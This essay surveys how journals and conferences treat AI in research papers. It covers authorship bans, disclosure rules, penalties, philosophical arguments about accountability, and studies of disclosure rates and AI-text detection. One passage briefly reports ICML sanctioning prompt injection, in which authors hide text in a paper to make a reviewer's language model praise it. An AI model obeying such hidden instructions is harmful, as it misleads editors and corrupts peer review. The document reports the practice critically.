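One of the two kinds of reason the journal gives is precaution. Philosophers have not agreed on the proper use of AI, and the technology is changing quickly. The editors therefore expect to revise the policy, and meanwhile they judge it less risky to be too strict than too lenient. This seems reasonable for a single philosophy journal, because a philosopher with a good paper can submit it elsewhere and a six-month delay does little harm. The argument would be weaker in medicine, where a late result can harm patients.

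The other reason is a view of philosophy as a discipline conducted "by persons, for persons", which aims at understanding and not merely at producing truths. The appeal to understanding doesn't justify the whole policy. A philosopher could get an argument from a model, study it for a year and understand it better than anyone, and the editors might still reject her paper. They would reject it because they require persons to do the philosophy, a requirement some readers may not accept.

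The policy is less convincing on language. Its first sample disclosure describes a paper that ChatGPT translated from German, which suggests that the editors would consider such a paper. Yet translation leaves the wording of every sentence to the model, while a German philosopher who writes in English and uses a model only to smooth her prose increases her risk of desk rejection.

### What authors must disclose, and where

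ICMJE asks authors to explain in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI, and to name the tool and its purpose. It makes no exception for small edits. Elsevier exempts checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but asks authors to declare substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content. At an Elsevier medical journal that follows ICMJE, an author who uses a chatbot to correct punctuation could find that one policy requires her to declare it and the other does not. Given rules like these, Heaton's 74% is not very surprising.

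Journals also differ on where authors should disclose their use of AI. Elsevier wants a separate declaration for help with the manuscript, and a description in the Methods section of any AI used in the research, in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, require authors at the *American Journal of Political Science* to disclose any use of AI in the research or the manuscript twice, once in the text or footnotes and once in a questionnaire. The JAMA Network's update, which NISO summarises in *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), advises authors on when and how to disclose a number of uses, and explains why the journals prohibit some.

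In May, PLOS already required authors to name the tools in a dedicated part of the Methods, describe how they used them and evaluated the output, and state which parts of the study or article the tools had affected. Under this policy, Kung and her colleagues would have had to report in *PLOS Digital Health* that ChatGPT had helped with their drafts. According to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*, PLOS updated the policy during 2026 to clarify the disclosure requirements and add answers to common questions. In December, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) set out the changes for that journal's authors and reviewers.

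Machine-learning conferences differ on disclosure. ICML only encourages authors to explain notable uses of AI in their research methods. NeurIPS requires a description if a language model is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, and exempts editing and basic help with code. arXiv's policy is roughly similar to that of NeurIPS, since it requires authors to report significant use, as judged by the standards of their own subject.

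ICLR asks for far more, and for 2026 it required authors to disclose any use of a language model. It justified this with its rule that authors must acknowledge all contributions and that contributors can expect credit. That was an odd justification, because nobody proposed to make the model an author.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 sets disclosure rules by task. Authors must disclose AI help with proofs, hypotheses, experimental design, implementing methods, cleaning data, translation and interpreting results. The policy only recommends disclosure for drafting parts of the paper, finding literature, brainstorming and writing code. Some of these divisions are hard to follow. For instance, implementing a method usually means writing code. The policy also requires an author to disclose that a model translated her Korean draft, but only recommends disclosure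 if the model wrote the draft in English.

The format of ICLR's disclosure is better than the list of tasks. The disclosure goes in a compulsory section that doesn't count towards the page limit, so authors can be thorough without losing space for the paper. In the sample wording, authors state which of the listed tasks they did *not* use AI for and how they checked its output, for example by having two authors test the code. Anyone who follows that wording and wants to hide a model's help with a proof has to write a false sentence, which is harder to explain away later than an omission.

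BJPS requires the most detailed record. Authors who used AI must include a statement immediately after the abstract. For anything more complex than translation, they must list the tools, the dates and the exact wording of their prompts, so that readers can reconstruct what they did. The Royal Society requires authors to state which elements AI generated, and its journals may also ask to see the prompts and outputs.

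Even a complete list of prompts may omit the most important information, which is how AI influenced researchers' decisions. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, criticises journals for asking whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, even though AI systems now help decide what to study. ICLR's list of tasks partly addresses this, but an author could not use it to show, for example, that a model's output led her to drop the experiment she first had in mind.

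### What happens on a breach

Journals mostly punish authors for concealing AI use. ICMJE warns that failure to disclose it may require corrective action and "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines go further. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, they recommend retracting, or formally withdrawing, published papers with any form of misrepresentation, and their examples include undisclosed AI involvement, identity theft and fictitious authorship.

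PLOS treats any failure to comply with its rules as misrepresentation, and may reject or retract the paper and notify the authors' institutions. BJPS and the Royal Society may retract a paper if they discover undeclared AI use. The Royal Society's journals may also reject submissions from authors who cannot produce their prompts.

The conferences are more concerned with false content. ICLR holds authors responsible for a model's substantial falsehoods, plagiarism or misrepresentation as if they were their own, and may desk-reject the paper. NeurIPS specifically lists hallucinated references, citations that a model invented or got wrong, as a violation of its code of conduct. Its 2025 policy let it revoke a paper's publication if the authors had not checked model-generated references. According to 404 Media, arXiv began in May 2026 to threaten authors with a one-year ban for submitting papers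 that are obviously AI-generated.

A paper with accurate but undisclosed AI-written prose is therefore misrepresentation at PLOS, while at ICML it breaks no disclosure rule.

ICML also punishes prompt injection, in which authors hide text in a paper to make a reviewer's language model praise it. The conference may desk-reject every submission by every author of that paper, including coauthors who didn't know about the hidden text. This rule is closer than most to arXiv's principle that each author is responsible for everything in a paper.

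The table sets out the rules at eight venues.

| Venue | Can a model be an author? | Permitted use | Disclosure | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE journals | No | No general ban; people review and edit the output | All use, in cover letter and paper | Corrective action; may count as misconduct |
| PLOS (May 2026) | No | Allowed if the ideas are the authors' own | All contributions, in Methods or acknowledgments | Rejection, retraction, notice to institution |
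| Royal Society | No | Language and searching; must not replace analysis or interpretation | All use, in the paper; prompts on request | Rejection or retraction |
| BJPS | No | Early reading lists, some technical work; arguments and prose discouraged | All use, after the abstract; prompts for complex use | Desk rejection or retraction |
| ICLR 2027 | A human must answer for the work (2026 policy) | No general ban | Listed research tasks, in a compulsory section; drafting optional | Desk rejection for falsehoods or plagiarism |
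| ICML 2026 | No | Writing and research | Optional | Rejection or sanctions for ethics violations |
| NeurIPS 2026 | No | Any tool | Important or unusual parts of the method | Loss of publication for ethics violations |
| arXiv | No | No general ban | Significant use, in the paper | Refusal, withdrawal or a one-year ban |

### Why they agree on authors and not on drafting

The rule about authors is based on accountability, because in any field a reader who finds an error needs someone to write to. Rules about drafting depend on whether the writing is part of the intellectual work, and fields differ on that.

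NeurIPS asks about the use of models in the method and exempts editing. A typical machine-learning paper reports a method and some experiments, and if the code runs and the results are right, it matters fairly little who phrased the introduction. A philosophy paper usually has no experiments. Its result is the argument, which often changes when the wording does. The editors of BJPS regard having a model write the text as closer to having it do the research.

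NeurIPS's rules provide some evidence for this explanation. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* explains that people must substantially write the text themselves in that track, which is for papers that argue for a view. The main track has no such rule. ICLR makes a similar distinction within a single paper. Authors must disclose help with writing a proof, where the text is the result, but not help with writing the prose around it.

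This can't be the whole explanation, because the Royal Society and ICML both publish experimental work and disagree about analysis as well as prose. The Royal Society says researchers may not delegate the interpretation of data to a model, while ICML allows it and holds them responsible for the result. The Royal Society's position was easier to defend when models could not interpret data well. Now that they often can, it depends more on the idea that scientists should do their own thinking, which is close to what BJPS believes about philosophers.

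### One paper, three venues

Suppose two researchers want to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice when people misspell their questions. They form the hypothesis, design the experiment and collect the chatbot's answers. A language model then writes and runs the statistical code, explains what the results mean and drafts the whole paper from the researchers' notes. The researchers rerun the code, check every reference and correct the draft. ICML and ICLR forbid submitting the same paper to two places at once, so the researchers try one venue at a time.

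Under ICML's 2026 rules, they would put their two names on the paper. ICML would encourage but not require them to mention the model's part in the analysis, and they would not need to mention its part in the drafting.

ICLR would require the extra section in 2027. The researchers would have to disclose that a model implemented the analysis and interpreted the results. If they followed the sample wording, they would also say that they did not use AI for the hypothesis. ICLR would recommend that they disclose the drafting too. None of this would count against the paper under the rules, but a reviewer might well check the statistics more closely, which is a good reason to require disclosure.

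A Royal Society journal should reject the same paper, because drafting a paper from notes goes well beyond improving its language. The researchers could partly defend their use of the model for analysis, since the rule forbids AI to *replace* them and they did check its work, but the model also interpreted the data. Disclosure would not make these uses acceptable. The researchers would have to interpret the results and rewrite the paper themselves, perhaps using a model to suggest statistical techniques and tidy the English.

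If the researchers said nothing about using a model to draft the paper, as ICML would have let them, the journal could retract the paper when it found out. It could also ask for their prompts and the model's outputs at any point, and reject the paper if they had not kept them. They would therefore have to save their chats from the first day, before they knew which venue would take the paper.

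## Is the case against AI authorship sound?

Nearly every venue that keeps models off the byline gives accountability as its reason. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every author of a paper must be accountable for it.
2. To be accountable, an author must be able to answer questions about the paper, consent to its publication, and bear sanctions if it turns out to be wrong.
3. A language model cannot do these things.
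4. Therefore a language model cannot be an author.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to list a model as an author has to reject a premise. The claim about what models cannot do has become somewhat weaker since 2023. The claim that every author must be accountable is harder to defend, because many human authors are not accountable.

### Explaining a paper and answering for it

Models can now do a fair amount of what is expected of an accountable author. They can explain a proof step by step, and Claude revised its own paper on the zeta function after its release. If accountability meant only being able to explain a result, some models would meet the standard better than some human authors.

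But explaining a paper is different from answering for it. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, one of the mathematicians who had checked the zeta paper, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which roughly means that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates all over it. The question had been open since 1947. His announcement came with nearly 100 pages written using Claude. In *Transformation*, a dispatch for Quanta Magazine, Kakaes quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who found the paper so badly written that it would take a while to check. Alpöge agreed and said the write-up was his fault. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument. Anyone who understands a proof can explain it, as Engel did, but Alpöge had released the paper in that state and took the blame for it.

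Accountability also has to last for years, and companies update and retire their models. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, point out that it is unclear when an updated system is still the same system. They raise this as a difficulty for quality control, but it matters just as much for a promise to answer for a paper. If a reader emails about an error in 2031, the reply may come from a different model working from old files, and she will get one only if somebody is still paying to run it.

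### The argument from moral agency

Resnik and colleagues base their own case on moral responsibility, which makes it much harder to overturn by improving the models. They argue that someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, had a relevant duty, and are a moral agent. They give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but cannot act on moral principles, so the blame falls on the parent, who had a duty to supervise. A researcher who uses an AI research agent is in the parent's position.

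They use "moral agent" to mean one that understands its duties and is motivated from within to act on them. They think current models meet neither condition, because there is too little evidence that models have the required properties, such as consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history, and emotions like guilt.

The points about consent and sanctions then follow. Resnik and colleagues hold that only a moral agent can validly consent to publication, by making an informed choice based on its own values. By that standard, neither GPT-3's yes in 2022 nor ChatGPT's no was valid. On sanctions, they compare a model to a car's fuel pump. A mechanic repairs or replaces a faulty pump, and it would be silly to blame it. On this view, a company that retrains or withdraws a model that fabricates data is making a repair, not punishing the model.

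The moral argument doesn't depend on how good models are at research, because proving better theorems doesn't make a model any more capable of guilt. Resnik and colleagues also cite work that doubts whether AI systems reason scientifically or have human creativity, but those doubts soon looked dated. Their review appeared on 7 October, and by late November Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes both proofs.

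The weakness of the case against AI authorship is its reliance on disputed philosophy. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower standard for moral agency and think current AI systems have a degree of it. The standard Resnik and colleagues use looks rather high, since they also count the lack of a body against models, and it is not obvious why an author needs one.

They remain open to a future system qualifying, but reply that an eight-year-old doesn't get the vote just because she will be an adult in ten years. The analogy is fair up to a point, but everyone knows when the child will turn eighteen, and there is no agreed test for moral agency in a machine. Journals could therefore keep the ban long after the reason for it had gone.

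Editors can probably avoid the dispute over what goes on inside a model. A model cannot give the undertaking that ICMJE's accountability criterion requires, because nobody currently has a way to hold it to a promise.

### Must every author be accountable?

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, grants that language models cannot answer for papers but denies that authors must be able to. In large medical studies, often no single person understands both the overall finding and all of the work behind it. Some fields rely on computer models developed over so many years that nobody can now reconstruct why they take the form they do. If accountability means being able to vouch for the whole paper, then requiring it of authors would disqualify many humans as well as language models, and would leave some important papers with no author.

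ICMJE's wording on accountability can be read as requiring only that an author make sure someone investigates any question about the work. Levy thinks this is too weak a requirement, because a research coordinator with no part in the study could meet it. But an author must meet all four ICMJE criteria, and the coordinator would fail the one on contribution, so Levy's objection fails. This reading still excludes models, because a model cannot guarantee that it will be running in five years, let alone that anyone will act on what it finds.

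Dead authors are a harder case. Paul Erdős died in 1996, and a new paper listing him as an author appeared as late as 2015. He could not approve the text, answer a question about it or suffer any penalty. One can reasonably reply that he did his share of the work as a member of the profession, and that his living coauthors answer for the paper. But that reply implies that an author need not be accountable as long as somebody else on the byline is. If living mathematicians can answer for Erdős's part of a paper, they can presumably answer for a model's part too.

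Collaborations are an easier case. ATLAS has no conscience or moral emotions of its own, but readers can use its name to find a spokesperson and a list of members. With a model's name, they can find at best a company, which may have had nothing to do with the paper.

Resnik and colleagues defend the responsibility requirement by pointing out that someone must be responsible when data can't be reproduced or an image looks fabricated. This is true, but it shows only that every paper needs an accountable person, not that every listed author must be one. A journal could require at least one human author to answer for the whole paper and still allow a model to be listed as a coauthor.

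So the standard argument is unsound, because its opening premise is too strong. A more modest case for the same rule rests on how people read bylines. Readers take the names as a list of people who answer for the work, and the list becomes less useful if some of those named do not. Listing a model also makes it easier for its coauthors to shift blame, which Resnik and colleagues describe as a well-documented tendency in hospitals, factories and universities. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* describes an essay whose contributors fear a "responsibility gap", in which heavy reliance on AI leaves no clear human responsible for an error. A dead coauthor creates some of the same temptation to shift blame, but dead coauthors are rare, and models could soon be on most papers.

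Pennock's definition of authorship in *AI and Responsible Authorship* fits this modest case. He thinks a scientific author's job is more to authorise the paper as a fair representation of the evidence than to write the text. On this view, a model that wrote every word would have done the less important part. But the definition is a convention about what a byline means, and a community could adopt another, as Agents4Science did when it required AI first authors. Its readers presumably knew not to contact those authors about the papers.

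### COPE's legal grounds

COPE's other reasons, about conflicts of interest and copyright, rest on a model's lack of legal status, so they would hold even if philosophers concluded that models are moral agents.

These reasons are weaker than they look. The conflict of interest that matters usually belongs to the company that sells the model, and it remains when an editor takes the model's name off the paper. A human author helps the reader by saying which company's product she used. Authorship also doesn't depend on owning copyright. US federal employees generally have no domestic copyright in what they write as part of their official duties, yet government scientists, including Resnik, who works at a federal institute, are still accepted as authors.

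American courts have so far rejected AI as an author under copyright law and as an inventor under patent law. A federal appeals court held that a work's author must be a human being, who may have used AI to make it, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's appeal in March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Thaler had also named his program DABUS as the sole inventor of two inventions, and another appeals court ruled against him because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a natural person, according to Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

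Neither ruling applies to whom a journal lists on a paper, and legislatures can change the law. Resnik and colleagues think companies that sell or use AI agents may want models to have legal status so that the models, rather than the companies, are liable. They add that legal recognition wouldn't settle the ethical question and might come slowly. US corporations have had legal rights for more than 130 years and can own patents, but they can't be inventors.

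### When the model did most of the work

The strongest objection in 2026 to the case against AI authorship is that a byline that leaves out the model can be false. Suppose an AI research agent designs a study, runs it and drafts the paper. A scientist then reads the draft and suggests a few changes. She has not contributed enough to be an author, and the agent is not allowed to be one. Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem.

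Their solution is to make people contribute more, preferably from the beginning. If it is too late for that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. This is good advice for a laboratory, where a second look at the data may well catch something. In mathematics it can be artificial. Once a proof is finished and a computer has checked every line, extra human work may add nothing except a reason to list the human as an author. If nobody does the extra work, the result is still true and others still want to use it, so somebody has to release it under some name.

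Giovanni Mongardi drew a bleaker conclusion in a blog comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon. Everyone condemns a researcher who buys a finished paper, even if he then rewrites it and learns what it says. Some people accept a researcher who asks a language model a known question, understands the answer and writes it up. Mongardi thinks nobody could tell these two researchers apart, and that nobody can therefore claim authorship of any result in a world where AI proves them.

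He is right that the finished papers could look identical. But buying a paper is wrong largely because the buyer hides the seller, and a researcher who openly says that a model found the proof deceives nobody. She can also claim some credit for understanding the proof and writing it up, although much less than she could for finding it.

To settle how much credit a paper deserves, Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit only for what is left. That includes choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, and taking responsibility for the mathematics. The proposal is unusual because it treats accountability as something that earns credit, while most people treat it as a condition of receiving credit. It would also be unstable, because the same lemma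 could earn a mathematician credit in January and none in June if a new model released in between could reproduce it.

### Fortnow's cases

Lance Fortnow tests these intuitions with several cases in a post on the Computational Complexity blog. In one, you and a student put equal effort into writing a paper by email. You later discover that the student was mostly pasting your emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow thinks the student should be removed as an author, but that it would feel strange to publish the paper as your work alone.

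The student should certainly come off the author list, since he did little except forward messages and probably can't defend "his" half. The strangeness is harder to justify. If you had typed the same messages into ChatGPT yourself, you would have got much the same paper, and under most venues' rules you would sign it alone and disclose the help. The difference is that you trusted the replies as a colleague's work. ICMJE expects authors to have confidence in the integrity of their coauthors, and yours was misplaced, so you would have to check the student's half again before signing alone.

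Under Fortnow's rule, a model becomes a tool once the public can use it, and its maker is no longer listed as an author. Accountability gives this rule some support, because only the company's staff can explain how an internal model produced a proof or run it again, while outsiders can do both after the model is released.

He would not list the mathematicians whose work went into the training data either, because authors cite the people they rely on instead of making them coauthors. That rule is right for a byline but less satisfying as a way to give credit, since a model often can't identify which of those mathematicians it drew on.

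The last case is an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes one. Fortnow says the author is whoever built it. He then asks about someone who merely tells an ordinary AI agent to be a research mathematician, and leaves the question open. One commenter proposed that the author should be the person who gave the prompt. Another replied that, in the case at hand, an AI had apparently written the prompt too.

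Building the system isn't enough to make someone the author of its papers. Zeilberger could explain his computer's proofs, but the builder of an AI that does mathematics without prompts might never have read the paper it wrote. She would then fail all four of ICMJE's authorship criteria, including final approval. She should still answer for the paper, because she started the system and let it publish.

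The gift shop example fits this case better than Resnik and colleagues may have intended. The parent pays for the plate, but nobody says the parent broke it. Likewise, the builder can be responsible for a theorem without having proved it. A byline can't show this distinction, because it presents the same people as both the source of the work and those who answer for it.

### Four criteria and a spanning tree

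On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* on ECCC, a preprint server for computational complexity. If you want to connect a set of towns by cable and know what each possible link would cost, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. A linear-time algorithm finds it in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network.

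Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that used random choices. The best one without randomness took about *n* α(*n*) steps for a network of size *n*, where α, the inverse Ackermann function, grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network that could physically exist. The gap hardly mattered in practice, but closing it had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson mentions that his wife spent roughly two years on it.

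Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas in their paper were "entirely generated by AI", the model 6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual intervention from people. They then verified the argument carefully and made it simpler and clearer. All three signed the paper without listing the model as an author.

The contribution criterion is the difficult one. The model clearly meets it, since it supplied the main ideas. Whether the three humans do depends on how much their later work counts. Verifying a proof is not normally enough, or every conscientious reviewer would be a coauthor. Simplifying one is a better claim, because a shorter argument that people can follow is itself an intellectual contribution, and mathematicians publish such arguments as papers. The three humans probably qualify, though a strict reader could say that they joined after the research was over.

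They comfortably meet the criterion on drafting or critically reviewing the text. The model probably does too, if it wrote the version they later simplified, but they do not say in their statement who drafted what.

The three people also meet the criterion on final approval, because they decided to post the paper. The model made no such decision, and its agreement would have meant little if they had asked for it. The three checked the whole argument and can commit to defending it, which the model can't do, so they are better able to take accountability than many coauthors on large medical studies.

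The people clearly meet three of the criteria and arguably meet the fourth, contribution. The model meets contribution, probably meets drafting, and fails the other two. If the strict reading of contribution is right, one of the year's best results in algorithms has no eligible author. That would be a good reason to relax the criterion for people who verify and rework a model's proof, since readers need to be able to reach them.

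### A separate place for machines

This arrangement works well for someone who reads the spanning tree paper, because she learns who had the ideas and whom to ask. But the byline will appear in many places without the sentence that explains it. Citation databases, CVs and reference lists will show three people as having solved a famous problem, and a hiring committee that counts papers may never see the acknowledgment of 6.2 Astra.

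One remedy is to record credit separately from accountability, with a category for machine contributors in the paper's metadata. A possible model is the "authorship-lite" tier that Levy considers for people who made a significant intellectual contribution but can't answer for the whole paper. He also considers making each author accountable only for their own part. That would work badly with machines, because nobody would be accountable for the model's part. Any machine category would need a rule that the human authors answer for the machine's part as well as their own.

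Resnik and colleagues suggest something close to such a record. They would give each AI research agent a unique identifier, like the ORCID numbers that distinguish researchers with similar names, and attach it to every publication the agent helped produce. They insist that the identifier would not make the agent an author, just as a serial number does not make a microscope one. Its purpose would be to trace faults, so that if one version of an agent tended to make a particular statistical mistake, researchers could find all the papers that might contain it.

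Yates (2026) objects to giving models this kind of prominence.

*AI companies have hijacked academic norms* argues that AI companies benefit every time a paper names their products, and that the praise for a new cure should go to the medical researchers who found it. Its author had faced criticism for failing to declare AI use in a physics paper. The worry about free publicity is reasonable, but it applies to ordinary disclosure as much as to a machine category, and readers need the information. Guo answers that authors should normally describe what the tools did without advertising a particular product. That would keep brand names out of papers, but it would also make it harder to trace a fault to one version of one model.

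In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts complains instead that naming a model and the lemmas it proved only distributes credit. She regards mathematicians who work this way as machine operators using a new method, and wants a full methods section, which could easily fill a page. By her standard, even the frank statement in the spanning tree paper, which gives the model and its effort settings, is closer to a credit than to a method. A machine category would have the same limitation. A hiring committee could learn from it that 6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas, but another mathematician who wanted similar results from the model would still need to know what Khanna, Putterman and Song had asked it.

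## Do authors disclose AI use, and can hidden use be detected?

Khanna, Putterman and Song stated that a model had supplied the main ideas for their spanning tree paper. Few authors are this open about using AI. Some leading medical journals ask everyone who submits a paper whether they used AI, and only 3% to 6% say yes. Yet the wording of published biomedical papers suggests that by the end of 2025, nearly nine in ten involved some help from a language model.

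### What authors declare

Two research letters in *JAMA* give disclosure rates for medical journals. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that Roy Perlis and colleagues examined more than 105,000 manuscripts that 13 JAMA Network journals received between August 2023 and October 2025. Authors declared AI use in 3.3% of them, and the share rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over the period. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 5.7% among 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in 2024. In earlier studies, the share of researchers who used AI ranged from 28% to 76%.

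Most authors who declared AI use said it was for help with language. This was the stated purpose in 68% of the JAMA declarations, and in 87% of the BMJ ones according to the team's conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) gives similar figures from a small sample of published disclosures, in which about 80% of authors reported proofreading or editing and only 3.5% reported generating text. Authors seem more willing to disclose uses that few people object to.

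Published papers contain even fewer disclosures. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. The count is probably too low, because they included only statements in the methods and acknowledgments, while many journals want the statement just before the references. In engineering, *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. Most were in Elsevier journals, where authors must add a separate declaration, so disclosure rates partly reflect whether journals ask for one.

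Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing. Some of these statements may tell readers very little. The same three paragraphs, which say that a model only polished the writing, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions with no shared authors. An AI detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, classified these paragraphs as AI-generated.

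### What the words show

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the highest estimate of actual use, based on 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. The researchers started with 379 words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". For each word, they projected its 2018–2022 trend forward to estimate how many papers would have contained it if nobody had used a model.

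Suppose a share *β* of papers had help from a model. Let *p* be the share of unassisted papers that contain a certain word, *m* the share of assisted papers that contain it, and *q* the share of all papers that do. Then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *βm*.

Nobody can observe *m*, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word, but it can't exceed 1. The share of all abstracts that had AI help, *β*, must therefore be at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *q* is the observed share of abstracts containing the word and *p* is the share projected without AI. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against a projected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts had AI help.

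One word gives a weak bound because many assisted abstracts don't contain it. The team therefore counted papers that contained any word from a larger set, tried sets of different sizes, and kept the set that gave the highest statistically stable bound. For full papers, this gave 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025 alone, with a standard error of three percentage points on the last figure. Earlier studies put the 2024 figure lower, at 12% to 16%, mostly because they used the raw gap *q* − *p* as their estimate.

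The value of *p*, the projected share of unassisted papers that contain a word from the set, is uncertain. People may have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary without using one to write, or may avoid words that would make them look as if they had. But a moderate error in *p* can have little effect on the estimate. If 95% of papers contain a word from the set and *p* is 50%, the formula estimates that 90% of papers were AI-assisted. If people's own habits had changed so much that the true share for unassisted papers was 60%, the correct estimate would be 87.5%.

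The 89% estimate counts every paper in which a model edited any part, so it doesn't mean that models wrote 89% of the literature. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of random 255-word passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. Rates for 2025 ranged from 28% for papers from the UK to 85% for those from South Korea, which fits the idea that many authors use models mainly to improve their English.

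### Why the two kinds of figure don't match

The gap between 5.7% and 89% does not measure how many authors hid their AI use. The BMJ figure is from 2024, when the estimate for full papers was 52%. It also covers submissions, many of which the journals rejected, while the word counts come from published papers in other journals. A grammar check, which many journals exempt from disclosure, may also add a few of the words that models overuse. A researcher who has a model write her statistical code should usually declare it, but her prose will show no sign of it.

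These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that, at the JAMA Network journals, authors from Taiwan declared AI use most often, in 7.2% of manuscripts up to May 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 80% of biomedical papers from Taiwan in 2025 had help from a model.

At ICLR, by contrast, authors disclosed some use of AI in 64% of submissions, but Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a detector classified more than half the text as AI-generated in only 9%. Nearly all the disclosures mentioned polishing the text, which that kind of detector mostly ignores.

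It is fairer to check the same papers for both disclosure and AI text. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 of them, including 11.3% of those from the final month, as containing more than 10% AI text. Only six of the 195 disclosed that a model had helped with the writing. Another nine articles disclosed such help but were not flagged, so the detector missed nine of the 15 known cases and presumably many hidden ones too. It also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before ChatGPT became popular, probably by mistake.

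He and Bu's best-known result is that only one paper discloses AI use for every 40 with signs of it. They estimated the amount of AI text across whole groups of papers and divided it by the disclosure rate, so the ratio can't show whether any particular author broke a rule. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes the 40 as papers "suspected" of using AI, but He and Bu did not identify individual papers. A more robust finding is that AI text increased about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without them.

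### Why authors keep quiet

Times Higher Education blames stigma for the lack of disclosure. That is plausible, but He and Bu counted disclosures and didn't ask authors why they had made none. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals rarely explain how they treat a disclosure. An author may fear that reviewers will score a paper lower if they know a model polished it. The medical journal *JCI* tried to address this in November, when Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, wrote that there should be no "penalty" for using AI and required every paper to include a statement about its use.

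In the JAMA data, manuscripts that the journals rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were more likely to include a declaration of AI use than those the journals accepted or sent back for revision. This doesn't show that the declaration hurt them, because authors who struggle with English or have weaker papers may use AI more. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that disclosing the use of AI for translation can reveal to a reviewer that the author is not a native English speaker, and they suggest hiding that part of the statement during review.

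Other authors may honestly think they have nothing to declare. Matsubara finds the line unclear between grammar checks, which are exempt, and editing, which must be declared, and one request to a chatbot can easily produce both. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* also suggests that authors differ over which uses they need to disclose.

Authors who don't disclose AI use also risk little. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, says that within two months three reputable journals asked him to review manuscripts that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, but in each case the statement was missing or incomplete. When he told the editors, they said they would do nothing, though he could raise the matter in his review. His evidence was his own judgment that the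 prose sounded AI-generated, which an editor might reasonably hesitate to act on.

### A conference that enforced its rule

Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track must be substantially written by people. The track's chairs allowed AI in the text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", though authors could also use it in the research behind the paper. On submission, authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

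*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* reports that the chairs then ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags any window above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% even if a model didn't write every word.

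On this first run, 273 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%, compared with 8.2% in the same track a year earlier. The chairs worried that a large window might be flagged because of a few AI sentences, so they tried smaller ones. They also had ChatGPT write ten "position papers" to see how many AI-written papers the smaller windows would miss.

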